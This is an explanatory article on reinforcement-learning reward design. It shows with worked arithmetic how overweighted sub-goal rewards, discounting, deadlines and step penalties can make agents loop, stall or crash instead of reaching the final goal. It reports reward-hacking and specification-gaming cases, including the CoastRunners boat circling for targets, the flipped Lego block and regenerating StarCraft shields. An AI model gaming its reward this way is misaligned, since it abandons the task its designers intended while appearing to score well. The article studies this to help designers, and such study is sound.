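# Reward weights that value a sub-goal above the final goal

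## Rewards, returns and the ranking they imply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. A human designer usually writes the rule that produces the reward. Engineers train both robots and language models this way.

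Designers seldom reward only the final goal, the outcome they want for its own sake. They often add rewards for sub-goals, intermediate outcomes that usually help to reach the final goal, and choose by hand how much each one counts, a number called the reward weight. If the weight on a sub-goal is too large, the highest-scoring behaviour can be to collect the sub-goal and never reach the final goal, as when a boat in a racing game circled for power-ups instead of following the track. Whether this happens depends mostly on how the total rewards for the two behaviours compare.

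### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer's door. The only route passes through a checkpoint, two steps from the depot and four steps from the door. The designer rewards the robot for delivering a parcel, which is the final goal, and for passing the checkpoint, because a robot that passes it is usually on its way to the door.

The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next: the robot's position, whether it still has the parcel, and how much battery remains. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving one step or waiting. A *policy* is a rule that sets how likely the robot is to take each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run, after which everything resets. The robot's episodes end when it delivers the parcel or when the battery runs out after seven steps.

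The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one run, usually with later rewards discounted. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, write it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward on the first step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full and a reward on the sixth step counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59 of its face value. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

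Real reward functions often have more terms than the robot's two, and each extra term needs its own weight. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers of control tasks commonly combine terms for task progress with terms for control cost or smoothness.

### Three runs and two orders

Suppose a delivery earns 10, each pass through the checkpoint earns *c*, and γ is 0.9. The table gives the returns of three possible runs for three values of *c*.

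| Run | What the robot does | Return | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes the checkpoint on step 2, delivers on step 6 | 0.9*c* + 5.90 | 6.80 | 9.50 | 10.40 |
| B | Passes on step 2, steps back and forth, passes again on steps 4 and 6, never delivers | 2.22*c* | 2.22 | 8.88 | 11.10 |
| C | Passes on step 2, then stands still | 0.9*c* | 0.90 | 3.60 | 4.50 |

Raising *c* from 1 to 4 changes every return but keeps the ranking at A, B, C. Raising it from 4 to 5 puts B above A. Passing the checkpoint then still earns only half as much as a delivery, but the robot can pass it three times in one episode, while it can deliver only once, and late enough that the reward is discounted.

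A reward function ranks every possible run by its return. It also ranks every policy by expected return, which is the average return of the runs the policy produces, weighted by their probability. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that the numbers mean nothing beyond this ranking. On their account, a reward of 7 has no meaning alone, and two reward functions mean the same thing when they express the same preferences.

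The ranking of runs depends only on the ratio of the checkpoint weight to the delivery weight, not on their absolute size. Multiplying both of the robot's rewards by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, gives +100 for finding the goal and −10 for hitting an obstacle as a possible reward for a maze. Without discounting, these rewards rank a run that reaches the goal after nine collisions (return 10) above a run that has no collisions but never reaches it (return 0). The designer may well agree with that ranking, but the ratio determines it even if nobody has thought about it.

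In a task that never ends, adding a constant *k* to every reward raises every return by the same *k*/(1 − γ), so the ranking stays the same. In a task with episodes, the ranking can change because longer runs collect the constant more often. If the robot at *c* = 4 gets an extra 2 on every step, the return of run A, which ends after six steps, rises to 18.88, while the return of run B, which lasts all seven, rises to 19.31. Looping now beats delivering, even though the checkpoint weight is unchanged.

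There is an exact list of the changes that are safe. Two reward functions put all policies in the same order, according to a theorem restated in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), if and only if they differ by some combination of three operations:

- multiplying all rewards by one positive number;
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action in a way that keeps the action's average reward the same;
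- potential-based shaping, which adds the (discounted) change in a score that the designer gives to each state.

Paying more for every pass through the checkpoint is not on the list.

### The reward hypothesis

All of this assumes that a reward function can express what the designer wants. Reinforcement learning is based on the *reward hypothesis*, which says, in Sutton and Barto's wording, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

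*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles on histories. It proves that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. Four come from classical utility theory: the preferences cover every pair (completeness), contain no cycles (transitivity), stay the same when the same third option is mixed into both sides (independence), and, for anything ranked between a better and a worse outcome, treat some gamble between those two outcomes as equally good (continuity). The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which then serves as the discount factor for that step.

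Some reasonable goals fail the test. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can violate independence. For example, if the goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping the average number of collisions under a limit, mixing in a very safe behaviour can bring a reckless one under the limit and so reverse a preference. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives can have this form, as minimum requirements rather than quantities to maximise. A different failure occurs if the designer accepts any policy that takes opposite actions in two given states, regardless of which action it takes in which state. No reward based only on the current state and action can rank exactly those policies above the rest.

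The robot's goal is not one of these hard cases, because a reward of 10 for delivery and nothing for anything else expresses it. Misweighting is a separate problem, in which a reward function measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. It can arise even for goals that meet all five conditions.

### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The *true reward* is the reward that would express exactly what the designer wants. It is easy to write down for the robot, but usually nobody can write it down for a household assistant or a chatbot. The *proxy reward* is the reward the designer trains the agent on. The robot's proxy includes a *shaping reward* for passing the checkpoint, which the designer adds to make learning faster, not because passing a checkpoint matters in itself.

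A *ranking error* is a pair of runs or policies that the proxy places in the opposite order to the true reward. In the table, the true reward (*c* = 0) gives run A 5.90 and runs B and C 0. At *c* = 5 the proxy puts B above A, which is a ranking error. At *c* = 4 the table contains no ranking errors. The proxy gives B and C different returns although the true reward ties them, but this isn't a ranking error because the true reward doesn't put either run first.

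*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy is "hackable" if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. The paper uses the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the equal weights are crude but do not reverse any ranking. If the kitchen's true value is 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), although their true values are 2.5 and 3.

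The definition is so strict that almost any proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies count, including those that act partly at random, a proxy avoids every ranking error only if it orders policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives all policies the same value. The delivery robot's proxy makes such an error even at *c* = 1, where it looked safe. The loop in run B scores 2.22 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward, while a policy that completes run A one time in five and otherwise never leaves the depot scores 1.36 under the proxy and 1.18 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues stress, however, that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. An agent may never come across the misranked pair, or may go straight past it to a policy that is better under both rewards, as a competent robot would at *c* = 1.

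*Reward hacking* ordinarily means an outcome in which the agent scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues try to set a threshold for "badly" and to exclude proxies that have nothing to do with the true reward. Their definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking is possible if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, a mediocre reference robot that delivers in half its episodes has a true return of 2.95. At *c* = 5, the best policy for the proxy is run B, whose true return is 0, so hacking is possible. At *c* = 4, the best policy is run A, which does not meet the definition.

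### Why designers pay for sub-goals

Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding sub-goals at all. They write that a chess program should earn reward only for winning, because one that also earns reward for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game. The reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A designer who knows something useful about how to reach the goal can build it into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of the expected return from each state.

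Designers ignore this advice because an agent that learns only from the final outcome may never learn. Suppose the delivery robot starts by acting at random, and only one of the four possible actions in each state leads onward. It reaches the checkpoint in its first two steps one time in 16 and delivers in six steps one time in 4,096. For a task of twenty such steps, the chance is about one in a trillion. Until the first success, every run earns zero, so the robot cannot distinguish promising runs from hopeless ones.

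Even when an agent succeeds, it is hard to tell which of its many steps deserve the credit. Training for language-model agents often gives every action in a run the same credit, which *VICT* (2026) names as one reason training on long tasks is inefficient. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes how this reinforces useless actions in successful runs and suppresses useful actions in failed ones. Rewarding finished sub-tasks helps with both problems, and the reward arrives before a long run ends, as *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) points out. How much it helps seems to depend on the model's size. One set of experiments covered in the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) found that smaller models benefit from rewards in stages, while larger ones converge faster with a simpler scheme.

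In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) studied web agents, which are language models that operate websites. They found that 42–49% of failures on 812 web tasks came from agents getting stuck midway, typically in unproductive loops. To address this, they had one model split each task into milestones, trained another to estimate progress through them, and added a reward for each increase in estimated progress. An open model's success rate on a benchmark of web tasks rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. The milestones alone cannot explain most of that gain, because 6.4% was the score before any of this training. WebRL, an earlier system that also used reinforcement learning, had reached 38.8%.

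The milestones were good but imperfect proxies for success. Wang and colleagues checked them against a set of runs. About a fifth of the runs that completed every milestone still failed the task, and about two fifths of the successful runs had missed at least one milestone. Wang and colleagues chose a moderate weight for the progress reward by experiment, because larger weights lowered the success rate. They also state that their version of shaping does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

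## When a sub-goal outranks the final goal

### The break-even condition

The delivery robot's best run changes from delivering to looping between *c* = 4 and *c* = 5. Runs A and B both pass the checkpoint on step 2, so that reward doesn't affect the comparison. Run A then earns 10 on step 6, worth 5.90 after discounting. Run B earns *c* on steps 4 and 6, worth 1.32*c* after discounting. The two runs are equal at *c* = 4.48. This is the *break-even value* of the checkpoint weight, the weight at which two behaviours earn the same return and a small change reverses their order.

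The battery keeps the break-even value that high, because it leaves time for only two extra passes. In many tasks nothing stops the loop. Suppose an agent can collect a sub-goal worth *b* every *k* steps for as long as it likes, while a final goal worth *G* lies *n* steps away and ends the episode. Collecting for ever earns a geometric series:

*b*γᵏ + *b*γ²ᵏ + *b*γ³ᵏ + … = *b*γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ)

Going straight to the goal earns γⁿ*G*. (These formulas discount a reward on step *t* by γ to the power *t*, one factor of γ more than the definition of the return in the previous section. The extra factor appears on both sides, so it cannot change which side is larger.) Collecting for ever therefore wins when

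*b*γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ) > γⁿ*G*

and the break-even value of the final goal is

*G* = *b* / (γⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − γᵏ)).

If an agent can collect a sub-goal worth 1 every 10 steps and the final goal is 50 steps away, the final goal's break-even value is about 15.6 at γ = 0.99 and about 105 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, an agent that maximises its return will therefore abandon a final goal worth ten times as much as the sub-goal.

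| γ | Return from collecting for ever | Share of its value that the goal keeps | Break-even *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.5% | 104 |
| 0.95 | 1.49 | 7.7% | 19.4 |
| 0.98 | 4.47 | 36% | 12.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.46 | 61% | 15.6 |
| 0.999 | 99.5 | 95% | 105 |

The break-even value is high at both ends of the table. A short-sighted agent gives almost no weight to a reward 50 steps away, while a far-sighted agent values both the goal and the hundredth sub-goal nearly in full. The lowest break-even value occurs where γᵏ = 1 − *k*/*n*, which here means γ ≈ 0.978 and *G* ≈ 12.2. If the goal is worth only ten sub-goals, the agent will therefore prefer to keep collecting sub-goals at every discount factor below 1.

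In this set-up, collecting for a while and then finishing never earns a higher return than the better of finishing now and never finishing. If each collection leaves the agent *n* steps from the goal, as before, the return from collecting a few times and then finishing is a weighted average of the returns from those two options, so it cannot exceed the larger one.

If the delivery robot's battery never ran out, the same formula would apply from the checkpoint onwards, with *k* = 2 and *n* = 4. The break-even value of *c* would fall from 4.48 to 1.54. With the same reward function, a weight of 4, which was safe with the small battery, would now make the robot loop for ever.

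Designers often choose the discount factor γ for reasons unrelated to how it ranks a sub-goal against the final goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with γ below 1, even when the real objective has no discounting. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues derive conditions under which discounting makes an agent fail to reach its goal. They regard the discount factor as arbitrary in most engineering problems, and argue that designers should write down a true cost, such as time or energy, and let the task end at the goal.

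### Deadlines

Without discounting or a deadline, an agent that collects the sub-goal reward forever earns an unlimited total, which no finite reward for the final goal can beat. In practice, most training uses episodes of limited length. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the return is then bounded and designers can set the discount factor γ to 1.

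Suppose the agent from the table has 1,000 steps and no discounting. It has three obvious plans:

- go straight to the goal and earn *G*;
- collect until time runs out and earn 100;
- collect for 950 steps, then walk to the goal in the last 50, and earn 95 + *G*.

The last plan beats endless collecting whenever the goal is worth more than 5, and it beats going straight to the goal whatever the goal is worth. The weight on the goal therefore affects whether the agent finishes, but not when. A designer who checks only the completion rate will see 100% and may not notice the 950 steps before the agent reaches the goal. Even an agent with no sub-goals to collect has no reason to hurry here, since a reward of 1 for success is the same on the last step as on the first.

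A deadline also changes the discounted case. At γ = 0.99, with 50 steps left, the five remaining sub-goals are worth 3.74 and the goal keeps 61% of its value, so pursuing the goal gives a higher return from that point if the goal is worth more than about 6.2. An agent that would abandon a goal worth ten sub-goals in an endless task now reaches it at the last possible moment. The delivery robot does the same if its battery lasts eight steps rather than seven. At *c* = 4, its best run is to pass the checkpoint, step back, pass it again and deliver on step 8, for a return of 11.30. Delivering on step 6 earns 9.50, and looping to the end earns 10.79.

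An agent needs to be given the time left if it is to finish at the last moment. Pardo and colleagues show this with a two-state task. The agent starts in the first state, where it can wait for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state and receives a reward of −1 there on every later step, so the best plan is to wait and jump just before time runs out. An agent that is given the time left learns this plan. For an agent that isn't, the best available policy is never to jump. A more realistic test used a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. Agents given the time left learned to hop forward and throw themselves at the end line, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". Without the time left and with γ = 1, a standard agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

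### Penalties

Penalties can cause the opposite of the endless loop by making the agent end the episode as fast as it can. Designers often penalize an agent for every step to make it hurry. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, and reaching a goal 80 steps away gives a reward of 50. A successful run totals −30. If the agent can crash on step 5 for an additional penalty of 10, that run totals −15. Crashing is the better policy, even though it has the largest single penalty in the reward function.

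In general, let each step cost *s*, let the goal pay *G* after *n* steps, and let a crash cost *P* after *m* steps. Without discounting, crashing wins when

*s*(*n* − *m*) > *G* + *P*.

In the example, the left side is 75 and the right side is 60. The designer could restore the order by raising the goal above 65, raising the crash penalty above 25, or lowering the step cost below 0.8. The better choice also depends on distance. With the original numbers, an agent 60 steps from the goal earns more reward by walking there, but an agent 80 steps away earns more by crashing, so a designer who tests only short routes will not see the problem.

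Researchers who train agents to imitate experts call these two tendencies *termination bias* and *survival bias*. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes termination bias as ending the episode early to stop negative rewards from accumulating. Survival bias is prolonging the episode to collect more positive rewards. Both arise because ending an episode amounts to a reward of zero for every later step, which is better than −1 but worse than +1.

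*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for such methods, includes a test for the problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A method biased towards stopping early will do well on the negative version and badly on the positive one, so running only one version could make a faulty method look good.

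Penalties can also keep an agent from pursuing the final goal. Suppose the only route to a goal worth 10 passes through a state with a penalty. If the penalty is 1, the best policy is still to go to the goal. If the penalty is 10, the best policy is not to set out, because the goal's reward comes after the penalty and is discounted more, which makes the total return negative.

### Size and rank

These failures can all occur without a sub-goal worth more than the final goal, and such a sub-goal doesn't always cause one. Suppose the agent can collect a sub-goal only once, and every route to the final goal passes through it. Every successful run then includes the sub-goal's reward, so an agent that stops after collecting it loses the final goal's reward and gains nothing. Finishing is still the best policy even if the sub-goal has a reward of 1,000 and the final goal has a reward of 1.

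A reward a thousandth the size of the final goal's can still outrank it if the small reward repeats on every step. At a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a reward of 0.01 on every step is worth 9.99 in total, while a goal worth 10 that lies 50 steps away is worth 9.51.

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, trained an agent on a small version of Pacman, in which the player wins by eating every food pellet before a ghost catches it. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and -10 for losing. The researchers varied the rewards for eating each pellet and surviving each step, and measured how often the agent won.

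| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | Win rate after 500 episodes | Win rate after 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 12.9% |

The player can eat each pellet only once and has to eat all of them to win. Making a single pellet worth as much as victory did no harm and sped up learning. But with a survival reward worth a tenth of victory, the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, stopped eating and usually got caught in the end.

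Zhai and colleagues also prove when sub-goal rewards are safe in deterministic tasks with no negative rewards and equal rewards for all sub-goals. Their central condition is that sub-goals are *one-way*, meaning that the agent can reach each one at most once per episode under any policy. They then distinguish two layouts.

In the *single-path* layout, every route to the goal passes through all the sub-goals in the same order, as in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player needs a key to open a door. The best policy still takes the shortest route to the goal, and the proof sets no limit on how large the sub-goal reward may be relative to the final one. Sub-goal rewards also reduce the computation needed, which Zhai and colleagues measure using value iteration. This method repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state from the values of neighboring states. The number of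 rounds needed equals the distance from start to goal when only the goal is rewarded, but the longest gap between one reward and the next when sub-goals are rewarded too. In their example, the number of rounds falls from eight to three.

In the *multi-path* layout, different routes pass through different sub-goals, and the agent needs only some of them. Most games that Zhai and colleagues consider are of this kind. Size matters again here, because a large sub-goal reward can draw the agent onto a longer route. If the agent can reach the goal without passing another sub-goal, it takes the shortest route there provided the goal is not too much farther away than the nearest sub-goal. Let *h* be the smallest number of steps between any two sub-goals, or between a sub-goal and the goal. When *G*/*b* is at least 1/(1 − γʰ), the extra distance has to be less than

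log(*G* / (*b* + γʰ*G*)) / log(1/γ)

and also less than *h* − 1. With γ = 0.9, *h* = 10, *b* = 2 and *G* = 10, the guarantee covers a goal up to 5 steps farther away than the nearest sub-goal. Raising *G* to 1,000 extends it to 8.

A companion theorem covers states from which the agent must pass another sub-goal before reaching the goal. It guarantees that the agent heads for the nearest sub-goal if γ + γʰ is at most 1 and *G*/*b* is less than 1/(1 − γʰ). These conditions are demanding, since at γ = 0.9 the sub-goals must be at least 22 steps apart, and at that spacing the goal can be worth only about 1.1 times as much as a sub-goal. (The theorem also gives a range of weights for γ + γʰ above 1, but as printed that range is empty because its lower limit is always higher than its upper limit.) Zhai and colleagues stress that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and their experiments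 succeed well outside them.

One of those experiments shows that a large sub-goal reward can make agents take longer to reach the goal when there are several routes. The agent had to cross a grid by one of three paths, each behind locked doors, and earned 2 for every key it picked up and every door it opened. The shortest path took 12 steps. After 3,150 training episodes, all the agents reached the goal. With a goal worth 10, they took 24 steps and earned 12 from keys and doors on the way. With a goal worth 1,000, they took 12.2 steps on average and earned 4.5 from keys and doors. The larger goal reward didn't help straight away, as both groups still needed more than 20 steps after 350 episodes.

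These guarantees no longer hold if sub-goals are not one-way. Zhai and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9, a goal worth 10 and a sub-goal worth 100 that the agent can collect on every step by walking into a wall, so the best policy is to stay there forever. They advise designers to keep repeatable rewards "relatively small" compared with the final one. This advice is sound but imprecise, and the break-even formula gives the limit. Here, a sub-goal worth more than 1 would keep the agent at the wall even if the goal were one step away, and a more distant goal would lower the limit further.

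The hand-set rewards of OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2 also gave more for destroying an enemy barracks (6) than for winning the game (5). Zhai and colleagues classify destroying a barracks as one-way, so the system could not collect that reward in a loop. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, count the finished system among those that challenged top human players. The smaller weights need a closer look. Each unit of gold earned only 0.006, but 834 units earned as much as a win.

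### Sizing sub-goals for fast learning

A sub-goal reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still slow an agent's learning. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) tested several reward designs on a row of 60 positions, with γ = 0.95. The agent started at the left end and the goal was at the right end. In the basic design, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step.

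They then added 19 sub-goals, one at every third position. In one version, they reduced the penalty at every sub-goal equally, from 1 to 0.7. In another, they chose the values using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, which produced rewards that rose towards the goal. The agent learned much faster with the rising rewards than with the equal ones, which were worse than having no sub-goals at all.

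Sowerby and colleagues explain the difference by how far ahead the agent has to look. For each design, they calculated the lowest discount factor at which walking to the goal is clearly the best policy. This minimum was 0.95 for the equal sub-goals and 0.82 for the rising ones, so even a fairly short-sighted agent would move in the right direction under the rising rewards. Rising rewards offset discounting and keep the next sub-goal more attractive than the last. When they gave every position its own value, the minimum dropped to 0.21.

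In that last design the method chose negative values for all the intermediate positions, which Sowerby and colleagues say keeps the agent from preferring them to the goal. An agent that circles among negative rewards only lowers its total, so in terms of the break-even condition, an endless loop can never bring a net gain. This is safe in the row of positions because reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode. In a task where the agent can also crash, negative rewards bring back the opposite danger, that the agent will end the episode early.

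Sowerby and colleagues' test on a small grid with a lava pit had such a second exit. The linear program set the step cost at 0.022, the goal at 0.61 and the lava at −1. Ignoring discounting and the occasional slips built into the task, the condition for crashing implies that jumping into the lava is worthwhile only if it saves more than 72 steps. Random choices rarely produce such a balance. Of about ten million random reward functions generated for the grid, only about 5,000, or one in 2,000, made the intended policy the best one.

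These results come from very small tasks and one simple learning algorithm, so the exact numbers will not carry over to a robot or a large game. The finding that badly sized sub-goal rewards can be worse than none is more likely to carry over, because it depends only on discounting and on how far rewards have to spread back from the goal.

### Wrong ranking or poor learning

When an agent reaches a sub-goal but never the final goal, the designer cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the reward function is at fault. The agent may have found the highest-scoring policy, or it may have learned a worse one.

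*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool, separates the two explanations with a calculation that a student can do by hand. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the episode and normally give a reward of −10. Every other step gives −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Jueng changes only the reward for falling into a pit.

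Under the usual definition of the return, the route to the goal earns

−0.1 × (1 + γ + … + γ⁶) + 10γ⁷ = 6.38

and the route to a pit worth *R* earns

−0.1 × (1 + γ + γ²) + γ³*R* = 0.857*R* − 0.285.

Falling into the pit and reaching the goal have equal value when the pit's reward is *R* = 7.774. The agent can fall into a pit only once, so it isn't collecting the reward in a loop. A pit worth 8 beats a goal worth 10 because it is nearer. The threshold rises with the discount factor, from about 6.2 at γ = 0.9 to about 9.6 without discounting.

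Jueng then trained ten agents with a pit worth 5 and ten with a pit worth 20, using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. All twenty learned to walk into a pit.

At a weight of 20, this is the best policy. It earns 16.86, far more than reaching the goal can, so an agent that learned perfectly would follow it too. More training cannot help because the reward function ranks the runs wrongly.

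At 5, the pit earns only about 4.0, against 6.38 for the goal, so the best policy under the same reward function is to walk past the pit. The agents never found this policy because the pit is closer and ends the episode, so every training episode stopped there before the agent could discover the goal. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits first mistaking it for reward hacking.

The designer has to change the reward if a pit is worth 20, but better exploration would be enough if it is worth 5. A wrong weight can keep an agent from learning the best policy even when it doesn't change which policy is best. The weight of 5 still contributed to the failure, because similar agents solved the task when falling into a pit was penalized by 10.

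Jueng's check works because the grid is so small that a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. In larger tasks, the designer can at least compare returns. If a run that reaches the goal, such as a human demonstration, scores higher than the agent's usual behaviour, the agent has learned badly. If the agent's behaviour scores higher than any successful run, the reward is probably at fault.

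In the Pacman experiment, the survival reward may have made endless dodging worth more than winning, or it may only have made the winning policy much harder to learn. Win rates alone can't show which happened. The win rate rose from 7.7% to 12.9% over the last 500 episodes and was still rising when training stopped. Comparing the total rewards for the two behaviours would show whether dodging was worth more.

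### The boat, the bicycle and the block

The best-known recorded case is the racing boat from the start of the previous section. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent on the game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a boat race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

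The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

That last comparison shows that the fault was in the ranking, not the learning, because the loop did outscore a finished race. In the break-even condition, the sub-goal is a set of three targets, *k* is the time they take to reappear, and the final goal has no reward of its own. The published account gives too little detail to calculate the break-even value exactly. As a rough guide, ignoring discounting, a finishing bonus equal to a fifth of the score of the average human player who finished would have brought that player level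 with the agent.

Changing the game would also have worked. If the targets had stayed down once hit, the agent would have had no reason to circle the lagoon more than once. Dharna and colleagues revisit the case and conclude that designers cannot judge a reward function apart from its environment. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage it to follow the path, provided the items do not reappear.

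They also collect later examples, two of which fit the same pattern to different degrees. In a set of battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, so the agents learned to stop short of destroying these units, let the shields recover, and damage them again. Regeneration made the sub-goal repeatable, just as the reappearing targets did for the boat.

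The second example is less clear. In a 2021 competition on NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of making progress. Completing the game is so rare that no agent could learn from a reward for completion alone. It is therefore hard to say whether the scoring ranked staying on the early levels above completing the game, or completing it would have scored more but the agents couldn't do it.

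*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an older case, in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

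Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a short chain of states. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step toward the goal adds 3. A step forward therefore gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting or a time limit, repeating the round trip forever yields more total reward than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

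Raising the discount factor γ can create the loop, even if the designer does it to make the agent more far-sighted and so more attentive to the final goal. From the far end of Klassen's chain, the goal is three forward steps and one final step away. At γ = 0.99, the endless round trips are worth about 50 and the run to the goal about 102, so the agent finishes. At γ = 0.999, the round trips are worth about 500 and the run to the goal about 106, so it keeps looping. The order reverses between γ = 0.995 and γ = 0.996.

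Klassen fixes this by subtracting 3 for each step back. The round trip then loses 2, which is just the penalty for taking two steps. This fix is an example of potential-based shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known faults of this kind to shaping rewards that were not potential-based.

The Lego block case has a different cause, though it resembles the others. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. Instead of stacking the red block, the agent flipped it over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward.

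If the two blocks are equally tall, the red block's bottom face ends up at the same height whether the block is stacked or upside down, so both outcomes earn the same reward whatever the weight on height. Changing the weight therefore can't fix the problem, whereas a large enough reward for finishing would have put the boat's runs in the right order. Krakovna and colleagues describe a repair that also measures whether the red block's top face is above its bottom face and whether its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block.

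## How small an error in the weights can be harmful

In some environments, a small error in the reward weights can be harmful, particularly if it comes from confusing what is good in itself with what is good because of where it leads. Most of the errors described so far have been much larger, such as a checkpoint worth half a delivery or a pit worth twice the goal, and are obvious once someone compares the returns.

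### Reward and value

The *value* of a state is the reward an agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. Under the true reward, the delivery robot earns nothing for standing at the checkpoint, but the checkpoint has a high value because a delivery is only four steps away.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

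A proxy reward *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the proxy treats a state's whole value as if it were reward. The definition allows the designer to multiply the proxy by a positive number or add a constant, since neither changes the ranking of policies in a task that never ends. Hand-set rewards for sub-goals often resemble this mixture of reward and value, because designers choose sub-goals for what they lead to.

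Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting. The value of a state is then the total amount by which an agent's rewards are expected to exceed the best long-run average if it starts there and acts optimally.

### Three states

Their example has three states:

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε on each step, so leaving takes 1/ε steps on average.
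- The *sub-goal* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the final goal.
- The *final goal* has a large reward, *M*, and the agent returns to the common state on the next step.

The best policy is always to move on. Each round then takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns *M* − 1. With *M* = 100 and ε = 1/50, that is 99 every 52 steps, or 1.90 per step. The worst policy is to go to the sub-goal and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

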